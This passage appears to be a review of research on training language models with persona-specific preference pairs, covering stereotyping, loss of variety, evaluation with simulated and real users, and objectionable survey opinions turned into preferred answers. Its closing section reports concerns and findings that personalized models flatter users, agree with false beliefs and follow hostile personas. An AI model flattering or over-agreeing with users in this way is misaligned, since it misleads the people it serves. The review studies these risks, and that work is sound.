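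To create the training pairs, models wrote ten answers to each question with an irrelevant attribute in the prompt. A judge rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the attribute had distracted the model and whether the answer acknowledged that the attribute was irrelevant. The chosen answer had to score 5, show no distraction and include the acknowledgement. The rejected answer had to score below 5 and either show distraction or lack the acknowledgement.

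They used DPO to tune three small models on these pairs, alone or mixed equally with general preference pairs. The last column shows how tuning changed the percentage of answers that people judged free of distraction.

| Model | Drift before tuning | These pairs alone | Mixed with general pairs | Undistracted answers, change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 | 0.222 | 0.204 | +3.3 |
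| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 | 0.247 | 0.234 | +6.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 | 0.224 | 0.223 | +12.3 |

Drift fell in every case, though hardly at all for Phi when it trained on these pairs alone. People's ratings of helpfulness stayed about the same. Fang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that directly rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning stable. This lowered drift too, but the share of Phi's answers that people judged free of distraction was 15 points lower.

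Before training, another model rewrote both answers in each pair into the same layout. Without that step, drift was about 0.1 higher for Gemma and 0.09 higher for Phi, which would leave both models worse than before tuning. Presumably the original answers differed in style, and the models learned that difference along with the intended one.

The acknowledgement is a questionable requirement. If the nurse asks how to settle an argument with a neighbour, an answer that begins by saying her nursing career is irrelevant has still brought it up. An answer that ignored her career could even become the rejected one if the judge had marked it down slightly for helpfulness. Dropping the requirement would let the data reward answers that leave the persona out.

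All of these questions were also chosen because the attribute shouldn't matter. A model could do well on them by always ignoring who the user is, and the published tests of drift, general ability and helpfulness don't measure whether the tuned models still adapt when they should. A persona dataset would need to mix such pairs with pairs where the persona should change the answer, so that the model mentions lifts when the nurse asks about hotels but gives her a plain list when she asks which countries use the euro.

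## Do the data stereotype groups and lose variety?

A model can use a persona sensibly and still give the same answer to everyone in that persona's group. For example, it might recommend trains to all retired nurses and tents to all students. The answers would differ between the two groups but not among the nurses, even though some retired nurses love camping. These data would treat each nurse as the average nurse, much as pooled data treat everyone as the average person.

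The variance of the answers $y$ splits into two parts, one between the groups $g$ and one within them:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid g]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid g)\big]$$

The first term measures how far apart the group averages are, and the second is the average variety inside a group. Dividing the first term by the total gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that group membership explains. If there are equal numbers of nurses and students, and 20% of the nurses and 60% of the students actually prefer the tent, the total variance is 0.24, and group membership explains 0.04 of that, or 17%. In the stereotyped dataset, the total variance is 0.25 and group membership explains all of it. Because the total is slightly higher, a builder who measured only that would miss the stereotyping.

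Group membership usually explains little of the variation in people's answers, but models exaggerate its share. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Hu and Collier that facts about annotators usually account for less than 10% of the variance in their judgements on language tasks. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69% of the variation among models playing survey respondents. For confidence in banks, the real figure is about 1.5% and the highest model figure about 67%.

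### Caricature and flattening in generated answers

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as an answer that both individuates and exaggerates. To measure individuation, they train a classifier to tell a persona's answers from default answers on the same topic. Individuation alone is harmless, since the nurse's travel answers ought to differ from the default. Exaggeration means that the answer is more about the persona than about the topic. To measure it, they find the words typical of each and draw an axis between the two sets of embeddings. If $c(S)$ is the average cosine similarity of a set of answers to that axis, the score is

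$$\frac{c(S_{\text{persona, topic}}) - c(S_{\text{topic}})}{c(S_{\text{persona}}) - c(S_{\text{topic}})}$$

A score of 0 means the answer matches the model's default answer on the topic, and a score of 1 means it matches what the model writes about that persona when given no topic. GPT-4's answers came closest to caricature for political and marginalised groups, and for general, uncontroversial topics, which are the ones a persona dataset is most likely to contain. For example, when GPT-4 wrote about computers as a nonbinary person, it focused on identity and activism, while its answers as "a person" were about computers.

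*Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models with 3,200 people in the US. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. The models' answers for nonbinary people and people with impaired vision were often closer to the imitations than to what members of those groups wrote. For example, when answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers' explanation is that online text rarely states which group its author belongs to, so a phrase like "a blind person" mostly appears in what other people write about blind people.

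The models' answers were also less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of five possible positions in 100 answers. These models date from 2023, but *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also found that models overestimate the share of a subgroup that holds its most common opinion.

The two faults tend to affect the same groups. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, had five open models describe themselves as members of 15 groups defined by race and gender. They counted "marked" words, which a model uses significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas, and measured variety by how far apart the embeddings of each group's descriptions were. Nonbinary personas had more marked words and much less variety. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas showed the same pattern compared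 with other ethnic groups. All the prompts were in English, yet up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group. A self-description is a natural place to mention identity, so answers about train refunds would probably show less of this.

Variety can also disappear without any stereotyping. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each. On 131 moral scenarios, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's answers. This low $R^2$ is less reassuring than it looks next to the result on gender roles, because a model's answers may hardly vary at all. Qwen3-4B, for example, gave the same answer for every persona in 17 of the scenarios.

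The same study found exaggerated differences between personas on a personality questionnaire. Each persona was high, neutral or low on a trait, and the researchers measured the gap between high and low personas in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). The gap was above 6 in every model that followed its personas closely. Xiao and colleagues note that psychologists call a gap of 2 "huge". That comparison is a little unfair because the personas were designed to have opposite levels of the trait. If a trait is normally distributed, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about 4 on this measure, so the models still exaggerate, but less than the comparison with 2 suggests.

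### Does a longer persona add variety?

Builders often add detail to personas, hoping to get more varied text. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) tested this in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, using 100 creative-writing prompts and 100 personas from PersonaHub. Each persona had a detailed version, such as a PR manager who knows about press releases for influencers, and a short version, such as "a PR manager". They measured repetition by compressing the answers to all 100 prompts together, since repetitive text compresses well. In the table, a lower compression ratio means more varied text. The human-written answers scored 2.51.

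| Model | No persona | Short persona | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, human length | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, human length | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Adding a persona helped a little, but making it more detailed added almost nothing. For Llama, telling the model to keep its answer no longer than the human one had three times the effect of adding a persona. Smaller models did not benefit from personas. Answers for the short and detailed personas were more alike when the prompt was more detailed, so a specific question may leave little for a persona to change.

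Compression measures variety in wording, but a preference dataset needs variety in content. Singh and colleagues' embedding results suggested a larger effect, since random personas made answers clearly less similar than sampling alone did. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) also found that personas made synthetic harmful comments more varied in wording and category. The evidence therefore favours using a persona over using none, but it gives little reason to expect more variety from a longer persona.

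Adding detail may even make personas more alike inside the model. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) started with personas that had only an age and a gender, then added attributes such as education and decision style. At each stage, they averaged the model's internal activations for each persona over its answers to a fixed set of questions and measured the distance between these averages. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 to below 6. In a marketing task, personas with only age and gender predicted people's behaviour with 61.8% accuracy, compared with 50.7% for detailed customer profiles written by experts.

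The result undermines the assumption that a 33-attribute persona must produce more distinctive answers than a short one. But a smaller internal distance doesn't mean that the answers have become more similar to the same degree, and a marketing profile may leave out the details that matter for a given choice. The nurse's difficulty in walking is also an extra attribute, and without it nothing would prompt the model to mention lifts.

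Generating more personas doesn't solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues increased the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 and measured how much of the range of real people's questionnaire answers the personas' answers covered. Coverage rose slowly and stayed far below what a sample of real people quickly reached.

### How *PLURAL* checks for both faults

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether their generated pairs kept the variety in the survey behind them. Two of their three tests use the averaged differences between preferred and dispreferred answers from which a classifier guessed each respondent's country. For respondent $i$, one of 100 from each of five countries, the average is

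$$v_i = \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \big[ e(y_w^{(j)}) - e(y_l^{(j)}) \big]$$

Here $e$ is an embedding and $n_i$ is the number of that person's pairs in the sample, about 50 on average. For comparison, they represented each respondent by that person's original survey answers, coded as 111 binary values.

**Variety between countries.** The classifier's 78.0% accuracy on the pairs, compared with 89.4% on the survey answers and 20% by chance, shows that the pairs keep much of what separates the countries. But stereotyping would raise this accuracy, because the countries would be easier to tell apart if every Brazilian's pairs expressed one "Brazilian" view. Some of the accuracy could also come from local details instead of values, since the subtraction doesn't remove details that appear mainly in the preferred answers.

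**Variety within countries.** The next test can catch that kind of stereotyping. For each country, Agarwal and colleagues measured the cosine distance between every two respondents, which gives 4,950 distances for 100 people. Survey codes and embeddings have different scales, so they divided each distance by the average for the whole dataset. They then compared the survey's distances $d$ with the generated data's distances $d'$ using the Wasserstein distance. For two lists of equal length $n$, each sorted from smallest to largest, this is

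$$W = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \big| d_{(k)} - d'_{(k)} \big|$$

The average $W$ over the five countries was 0.051, so a typical distance would have to change by only about 5% of the overall average to make the two lists match. If each country had been reduced to a single type while the countries still differed from one another, the distances within countries would have shrunk relative to that overall average, and $W$ would have been much larger.

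However, because the test divides by the average, it can't detect shrinkage that affects all respondents equally. The generated data could contain half the real variety and still score perfectly. The test also doesn't measure which respondents are close to each other. Suppose two devout Brazilians agree with each other and disagree with a secular neighbour. If the generated data placed one of the devout respondents close to the neighbour and the other far from both, the list of distances would be unchanged. Random differences between scenarios can also add distance between people with identical values. Correlating the two distances for each pair of respondents would be a stronger check.

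In the last test, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the model reused one story for everyone of a type, such as every elderly Japanese man who values family. They grouped respondents with similar demographics and values, then compared the questions written for them. In 3.3% of the 150,070 comparisons, the questions had a cosine similarity above 0.75.

That threshold is generous. In the paper's example of two questions at exactly 0.75, two people in rural Zimbabwe, each with a family that depends on them, ask what to do if the country calls on them to fight. The details differ, but the dilemma is nearly the same. The 3.3% is also hard to interpret if the comparisons mixed questions from all 41 groups of survey items, as the description suggests. Only about one comparison in 41, or 2.4%, would then involve the same group of items, so the overall figure could be low even if the questions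 within each group were very repetitive. The test also covers only the questions, so it would miss answers that repeat the same advice for many different stories.

### What training does to the variety

Even if the data keep the differences between countries, a model trained on them may not. Agarwal and colleagues tuned one model per country and scored each on the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, the study of managers that they also used to compare *PLURAL* with PersonaHub. For two countries $a$ and $b$, the distance between their profiles is the average gap across the dimensions:

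$$D(a,b) = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{d=1}^{9} \left| \mu_{a,d} - \mu_{b,d} \right|$$

They averaged $D$ over all ten pairs of countries, once using the tuned models' scores and once using GLOBE's own. The ratio is the share of the variation between countries that the models kept:

$$\frac{\bar D_{\text{models}}}{\bar D_{\text{countries}}} = \frac{0.089}{0.494} \approx 18\%$$

Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred answers and ignores the dispreferred ones, kept more of it:

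| Training | Variation kept |
|---|---|
| DPO, one pass through the data | 18% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, two passes | 30% |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the training method causes much of the compression, since the same data gave different results with different methods. But the gap between the methods is only 5 points when the amount of training is equal. The other 7 points came from a second pass, which they didn't try with DPO. All the models also started from the same Llama model, so light training may have left them close to it.

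A score of 100% may not have been attainable. GLOBE's country scores come from questionnaires, while the models' scores come from a judge rating their answers to dilemmas, and the two methods may spread countries out differently. Scoring *PLURAL*'s preferred answers with the same judge would give a fairer ceiling. The ratio also doesn't measure variety within a country. Each model combines the preferences of 100 people who disagree, and DPO can make the model almost certain to give an answer that only a modest majority of them prefers.

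Training a model to imitate persona-related text doesn't reliably protect variety either. Xiao and colleagues compared models before and after supervised fine-tuning on character role-play. Coverage, the share of real people whose questionnaire answers were similar to those of at least one simulated persona, fell from 47% to 16% for a Llama model and from 64% to 56% for a Qwen model. Learning to play fictional characters is a different task from learning what users prefer, so the size of the loss may not carry over.

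### Ways to keep more variety

The best-supported remedy is to change how the candidate answers are written. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of five countries, people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred, and the English answers of 21 models matched only 41% of those preferences. Having one model write four contrasting answers together brought in many of the missing values. It also improved what models learned through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO.

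Using several models helps less reliably. *Beyond Alignment* (2026) simulated groups of agents from 19 cultures and found that every group built on a single model had less diverse values than people do. Mixing models narrowed the gap without closing it. Zhang and colleagues got little benefit from 21 models when each answered separately, probably because the models have the same default values.

Rewording the persona can reduce stereotyping. Lutz and colleagues got fewer stereotyped descriptions, and survey answers closer to people's own, when the prompt presented the persona's details as an interview or used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found that names usually brought the answers for Black personas closer to what Black participants wrote. However, a name can't convey that someone has impaired vision, and people with impaired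 vision were among those the models portrayed worst. Raising the temperature was no substitute for rewording, because GPT-4 became incoherent at a temperature of 1.4 and was still less varied than people on three of four measures.

A builder who mainly wants variety may not need demographic labels. In the same study, short personas about pets, meals and hobbies produced the widest range of answers in three of the four models. *Persona Generators* (2026) uses a language model to evolve programs that write personas, keeping the programs whose personas cover the widest range of traits and opinions. The resulting personas covered a wider range than those from several baselines. Because this method aims to cover every kind of opinion rather than match how common each one is, its personas would suit training better than estimating what a population thinks.

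Another option is to change the loss. *MixDPO* (2026) replaces DPO's fixed $\beta$ with a learned distribution, so strong and weak preferences can affect the model differently. The distribution stays wide when a dataset contains conflicting judgements, and a builder can use its width as a rough measure of disagreement. This method would complement personas rather than replace them, because the width doesn't show who disagrees.

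### Should the data include objectionable preferences?

Keeping the real variety of opinion means keeping some opinions that many people find objectionable. If a respondent to the Integrated Values Survey strongly indicated that bribery is justifiable, or that men should have more right to jobs than women, *PLURAL* contains answers in favor of that view. Agarwal and colleagues keep these answers because, on principle, they don't impose their own values on the data.

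There is a good case for keeping the answers. Deleting them would make a country look more united than it is, and closer to the builder's own views, and would affect some countries far more than others. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that a single standard for everyone lets dominant groups suppress minority perspectives, and a builder who filters opinions applies such a standard. Researchers can't recover views that nobody recorded, though they can remove views from a complete dataset later.

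The case for limits starts from the fact that a preference pair trains a model as well as recording an opinion. *PLURAL* turns a single ticked survey answer into a persuasive argument and marks that argument as something a model should write more often. Suppose a respondent who thinks bribery is justifiable asks whether to pay an official to speed up a building permit. The preferred answer would argue for paying, which would harm applicants who can't or won't pay. The respondent might not even want this advice, since someone can think bribery is sometimes justifiable without wanting an assistant to recommend it.

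Training one model per country makes the problem worse, because the views of some respondents shape the answers for everyone. The model could tell a woman asking for career advice that men should come first, although she never expressed that opinion. A model given her own persona might avoid this.

Averaged over five countries, *PLURAL* barely moved the tuned models' scores for gender equality towards the countries' own. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the base model's safety training may have limited the change, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a measure of cultural fit would count a model's refusal to argue for unequal treatment as an error.

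Singh and colleagues took the opposite approach and left questions of value out of the data for *FSPO*, partly because they were concerned that personalization could create echo chambers or amplify harmful views. The method itself has no such restriction. They also tested it on PRISM, where many conversations are about values, and they acknowledge that they do nothing explicit to reduce the risk if others use it for politics.

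Leaving out values also has a drawback. A grieving user who wants a religious reply is expressing a value, and a model trained without such preferences will probably give a secular reply by default. Values are also hard to separate from other preferences, since advice about a family weekend can depend on religion or on who is expected to cook.

A builder could keep every respondent's opinion in the dataset but exclude a pair from training when its preferred answer recommends harming someone else. This rule would settle the bribery example fairly easily. It would be harder to apply when a user asks whether his wife should give up her job, because people disagree about whether saying yes is harmful, and the builder would have to take a side.

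## Do models trained on the data serve real people better?

If the training works, a real retired nurse should prefer the tuned model's travel advice to the advice she gets now. Few researchers have tested this with real people. Most have a language model play the user and choose between two answers, which is easy to repeat thousands of times. The studies with people are smaller, and their participants answered different questions.

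### Results with simulated users

Singh and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on *FSPO*'s pairs and tested it on synthetic users and questions that were not in the training data. The model read a few of a user's earlier choices and then answered a new question. In a second version, it first guessed the user's description from those choices, then used the guess when answering. A judge model, given the user's true description, compared each answer with one from the untuned model.

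| Model | Information about the user | Wins against the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | Earlier choices | 63.2% |
| Tuned on pooled pairs | None | 72.4% |
| *FSPO* | Earlier choices | 82.6% |
| *FSPO*, guessing the description first | Earlier choices | 90.3% |
| Untuned | The true description | 90.9% |

The model tuned on pooled pairs had no information about the user but won 72.4% of the time. More than two-thirds of *FSPO*'s margin above 50% could therefore come from answers that most of the synthetic users prefer or that the judge favors. Giving the model the user's choices added about 10 points, and having it predict the user's description added another 8.

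The untuned model did as well as the best tuned one when its prompt included the true description of the user. So the training seems to help mainly with inferring who the user is, which matters because real users rarely supply a description. However, the judge was also given the description and might have scored answers higher for repeating it.

In another test, synthetic users at five levels of education wanted explanations pitched at their level. The untuned model won 92.4% of comparisons when its prompt included the user's earlier choices, and *FSPO* raised this to 97.8%. With 550 users who each knew more about some fields than others, the figures were 81.4% and 91.8%. The gap was 19 points on the general questions in the table. Training helped more when a few examples revealed less about the user.

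Tang and colleagues had less success putting descriptions of users in the prompt. They compared the untuned Zephyr with a model tuned on other celebrities' pairs, each with and without a description. GPT-4 had inferred the descriptions from a few of each celebrity's preferred answers. The four versions answered two questions for each of the 50 celebrities, and GPT-4 judged each version's answers against every other version's.

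| Model | Average wins, no description | Average wins, with description |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 48% | 42% |
| Tuned | 47% | 63% |

Zephyr with a description lost to Zephyr without one by 45 to 55. This is weak evidence that the description did harm, because 100 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time. The tuned model beat plain Zephyr 64 to 36, which is much harder to explain by chance. Without a description, the tuned model was no better than Zephyr. It started from an earlier version of Zephyr that lacked general preference tuning, so some of its training may have only made up for that lack.

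The tuning also made the model do better on tests of safety and factual accuracy and worse on tests of reasoning, whichever celebrity's description it received. Tang and colleagues suggest the gains came from GPT-4's labels, which would mean the model picked up some of GPT-4's general standards along with the celebrities' tastes. They suspect reasoning suffered because the training questions called more for facts than for reasoning.

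Balepur and colleagues measured a different drawback. They used Prometheus, an open model built for comparing answers, to compare what their persona-trained model wrote for a persona with what an ordinary DPO model wrote without one. On everyday dialogue, Prometheus rated the persona-trained model's answer better suited to the persona in 56% of cases and worse in 19%. When it judged which answer was better in general, it preferred the persona-trained model's in 25% of cases and the ordinary model's in 49%.

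Some of those personas fitted the question badly because Balepur and colleagues had taken them from similar questions in the training data. With a persona inferred from the test question's own answers, the loss in quality shrank to 34% against 39%. Some loss of this kind is part of personalization, since an answer about lifts and short walks will always look less useful to a reader who has no trouble walking. Prometheus is also imprecise, since its judgements about personalization matched those of two of the researchers only 62% of the time.

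### A survey of cultures as the yardstick

Agarwal and colleagues used a more independent test, scoring their country models against GLOBE, the study of managers, which had no role in generating the data. A model judge still rated the answers, but the target came from people. Tuning on *PLURAL* cut the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), and the reduction was statistically significant in all five countries.

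The alternatives did worse:

- **Naming the user's country in the prompt** cut the error by 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these changes was significant.
- **Giving the model the country's GLOBE scores** often brought no improvement, although the prompt then contained the very numbers the test was looking for.
- **Tuning on Community Alignment**, the dataset of human choices from five countries, helped moderately in India and not in Brazil. It supplied about 54,000 pairs for India and 33,000 for Brazil, against about 18,000 each from *PLURAL*.

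The second result probably reflects the limits of an 8-billion-parameter model. A larger one might be able to turn a score for assertiveness into suitable advice about a pay rise. The third result is more impressive because it suggests that generated pairs about values can be more useful for this purpose than a larger number of real choices. But *PLURAL*'s pairs focus on values by design, while people in Community Alignment also chose answers for their style and detail.

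On average, the tuned models moved closer to their countries on seven of GLOBE's nine dimensions. They moved further away on humane orientation, which concerns kindness and generosity. Tuning didn't reduce general knowledge. The model tuned for Brazil scored 63.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, up from 63.2% before tuning.

How much of the improvement is specific to each country is less clear, because the tuned models stayed so close to one another, with an average distance of 0.089. For any other country's model, the error against India can't exceed the Indian model's own error plus the distance between the two models:

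$$E(\text{other model}, \text{India}) \;\le\; E(\text{Indian model}, \text{India}) + D(\text{other model}, \text{Indian model})$$

The Indian model's error is 0.943, compared with 1.304 for the untuned model. A model at the average distance from the Indian model would have an error of at most 1.032. If that distance is typical, a model tuned for Japan or Brazil would still be about 21% closer to India than the untuned model, and roughly three-quarters of the Indian model's improvement would come from a change that all the country models share. Scoring every model against every country would show how much of the improvement is shared.

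### What people chose

Three of the projects also put their models' answers in front of people. The questions they asked were not the same:

| Study | Who judged | What they were asked | Result for the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 50 people | Which answer do you prefer? | Won 68.2% against the untuned model and 72.3% against one trained by imitation |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan | Which answer is more typical of your country's values? | Won 66% against the untuned model and 57% against Community Alignment |
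| Balepur and colleagues | 8 students | How well does each answer fit the persona you wrote? | Clearly higher ratings on one set of questions, slightly higher on the other |

Singh and colleagues came closest to testing whether models trained on persona-specific data serve real people better. Participants first chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and the model received those choices. Participants then chose between that model's answer and another model's on each of 11 new questions. The instructions were to choose "based on your individual preferences and which response you find the most helpful".

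To keep superficial differences from deciding the result, the researchers told the untuned model to write about 250 words in plain paragraphs, as the tuned model did, and matched the number of viewpoints in the two answers. These controls make the comparison fairer but less realistic, since an assistant could normally use a list. The questions were harmless requests for recommendations, as in the training data.

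People preferred the tuned model less often than the simulated users had (68.2% against 82.6%), but still too often for chance to explain. However, participants may have liked the tuned model's answers for reasons unrelated to their own nine choices. In the simulation, the model tuned on pooled pairs beat the untuned one 72.4% of the time without any information about the user, and Singh and colleagues did not test that model with people. Giving the tuned model another participant's choices would have shown how much each person's own choices mattered.

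*PRISM-X* (2026) by Kirk, Leqi and colleagues compares a personalised fine-tuned model with a non-personalised fine-tuned model and an untuned one. Participants saw answers from four models to the same prompt and picked their favourite. They chose the personalised model in 31.8% of trials, where chance would give 25%. After longer conversations, they were 1.7 times more likely to rank the personalised model first than the untuned one. The figure for the non-personalised fine-tuned model was 1.6. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from fine-tuning on people's preferences, and only a little from personalisation.

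The same participants chose a model with their details in its prompt less often than the generic model, with odds about 20% lower, partly because the prompted model wrote shorter answers. *PRISM-X* fine-tuned models on real preferences, so its results are evidence about how to personalise a model but not about whether generated pairs are good enough.

Singh and colleagues also applied their training method to PRISM's human choices. The resulting model correctly predicted 82.8% of the choices it had not seen, compared with 61.7% for a model trained on pooled data. This is good evidence that learning from a user's earlier choices helps predict their other choices. But PRISM's participants supplied the labels, so the result doesn't show that the synthetic data helps either.

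Agarwal and colleagues asked a question that is further from personal preference. In one of their scenarios, someone wonders whether to compete with several coworkers for a senior job. One answer recommends competing, and the other holding back to protect the relationships. A Japanese evaluator might call the second answer more typical of Japan but still want the first. One evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasises harmony but added, "I personally place more importance on individual expression and human diversity."

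The evaluators answered a second question, about which response matched their own values. Agarwal and colleagues asked it mainly to help people separate their own views from their country's. They left the answers out of their analysis because the sample was too small to estimate a population's values from individual opinions. For personalization, though, this question is more useful than the first.

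The results on typicality also varied by country. The tuned model beat the untuned one 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan, but only 58% in Brazil, which was not significantly above chance. It beat the model trained on Community Alignment 62% of the time in India and 52% in Brazil, and the combined 57% was not significant. Agarwal and colleagues picked the 36 questions on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This made differences in values easier to see, so evaluators would probably have been closer to evenly split on ordinary questions. The evaluators were also mostly young men in India and Brazil, as the researchers acknowledge.

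Balepur and colleagues had eight students write 144 personas for 12 questions that students might ask, such as how to look for a job. Each student then rated answers from the persona-trained model and an ordinary DPO model, both given the persona. On advice questions, the persona-trained model's answers fitted the personas significantly better and answered the questions equally well. On dialogue, its answers fitted the personas slightly better but answered the questions worse, by a slightly smaller margin.

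Each student wrote several personas for the same question, so the personas can't all have described the student accurately. The ratings mostly show that the model can follow a stated need. That is useful, since the nurse could tell an assistant that she has trouble walking. But the ratings don't establish whether she would prefer the resulting answer, especially when her description omits something that matters to her.

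The highest figure comes from Dey and colleagues' user studies of book descriptions, in which people preferred *GRAVITY*'s output more than 86% of the time. A book description is meant to make a book appealing, so a livelier one can win with almost any reader. *GRAVITY*'s small advantage over simpler pairs, as judged by a model, is a better guide to the value of a detailed profile.

### Two studies with little or no benefit

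Two recent studies of personalised answers found less encouraging results. Both gave the model information about the user in its prompt, a method many assistants use today, and neither tested a model tuned on persona-specific pairs.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, started with 550 real conversations by 50 users. Models extracted facts about each user from these conversations, and three annotators decided which facts were relevant to a new question. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered the question twice, once using the relevant facts and once without them. The same annotators rated their preference on a five-point scale without knowing which answer used the facts.

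The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be either worse than the generic ones or tied with them. The average rating was only slightly above neutral for the two best models, and below neutral for Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. The annotators had already removed the facts they considered irrelevant, so an assistant without that help would probably do worse.

The models had difficulty choosing relevant facts. Each annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant to the question, while the models marked 40% to 60%. Many of the facts were also doubtful. The most common fault was overgeneralising, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. A persona dataset avoids this problem by supplying a description of the user, but a deployed model needs another source for it.

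Zhang and colleagues also had the five models judge the answers. All of them rated personalised answers higher than people did, and the best correlation with the human ratings was about 0.37. Several open models preferred answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user ("Given your interest in machine learning..."), while people were indifferent to such remarks. Models that included these remarks more often in their own answers also tended to favour them more as judges. This pattern is tentative because it rests on only five models, but it is a reason to distrust win rates from simulated users when the judge and the writer are similar models.

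The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, and they agreed with one another only modestly (a weighted kappa of 0.31). The users themselves might have valued some of the personal touches more, or found them more intrusive.

In the other study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), people judged answers to their own problems. In this preregistered trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: one had no information about the person, one received summaries of their earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a long survey. After each conversation, participants rated, among other things, how useful the chatbot was and how close they felt to it.

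Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it made no significant difference to how useful, competent or appropriate they found the chatbot. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the five days in all three groups, so researchers without a control group could easily have mistaken the effect of familiarity for an effect of personalization.

Personalisation did affect whether people expected to follow the advice. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to do so than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know people too soon may put them off. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with conversation summaries had no earlier conversations to draw on in the first session. As the researchers note, it had the same instructions on how to personalise, and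 these may have changed its answers. The group with survey profiles largely caught up with the control group over the following days.

Singh and colleagues' participants compared two answers side by side, where even a slight advantage can decide the choice. In this trial, Akbulut and colleagues' participants saw and rated only one version, as someone using an assistant at home would. People could prefer one version's answers in two-thirds of direct comparisons and still be no more satisfied with it at the end of the week. Prompting may also be weaker than tuning, as it was in *PRISM-X*, so a five-day trial of a tuned model could have a different result.

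### Flattery and echo chambers

A model that learns what people like to hear may also learn to agree with them. Singh and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both raise the concern that personalization could create echo chambers, in which users get only answers they already agree with. Tang and colleagues warn that it could also make flattery worse. Neither team measured these effects. Balepur and colleagues give examples in which their persona-trained model followed a hostile or irrelevant persona and produced biased or inaccurate text, but they did not count how often this happened.

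The preference tests can't detect the problem, because a model may win them by flattering the user. If the nurse believes that a rail pass is always cheaper than single tickets, she may prefer the answer that agrees with her. In tests by Wang and colleagues, user information in the prompt made models agree too readily, but tuning on persona-specific pairs could have a larger or smaller effect.

Akbulut and colleagues measured a related risk, that people trust a personalised chatbot too much. At the end of the trial, participants had to list plausible new uses for a household object, and the chatbot offered some suggestions that were physically impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on avoiding these. Participants with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The group whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations may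 have accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

The trial did not measure flattery, which Akbulut and colleagues leave for future research. As a simple first test, a builder could write false statements that a persona would like to be true and count how often the model agrees with them before and after tuning. Echo chambers would take longer to study because they concern the range of views a person meets over weeks or months. Even five days of conversations about set topics would reveal little about that range.
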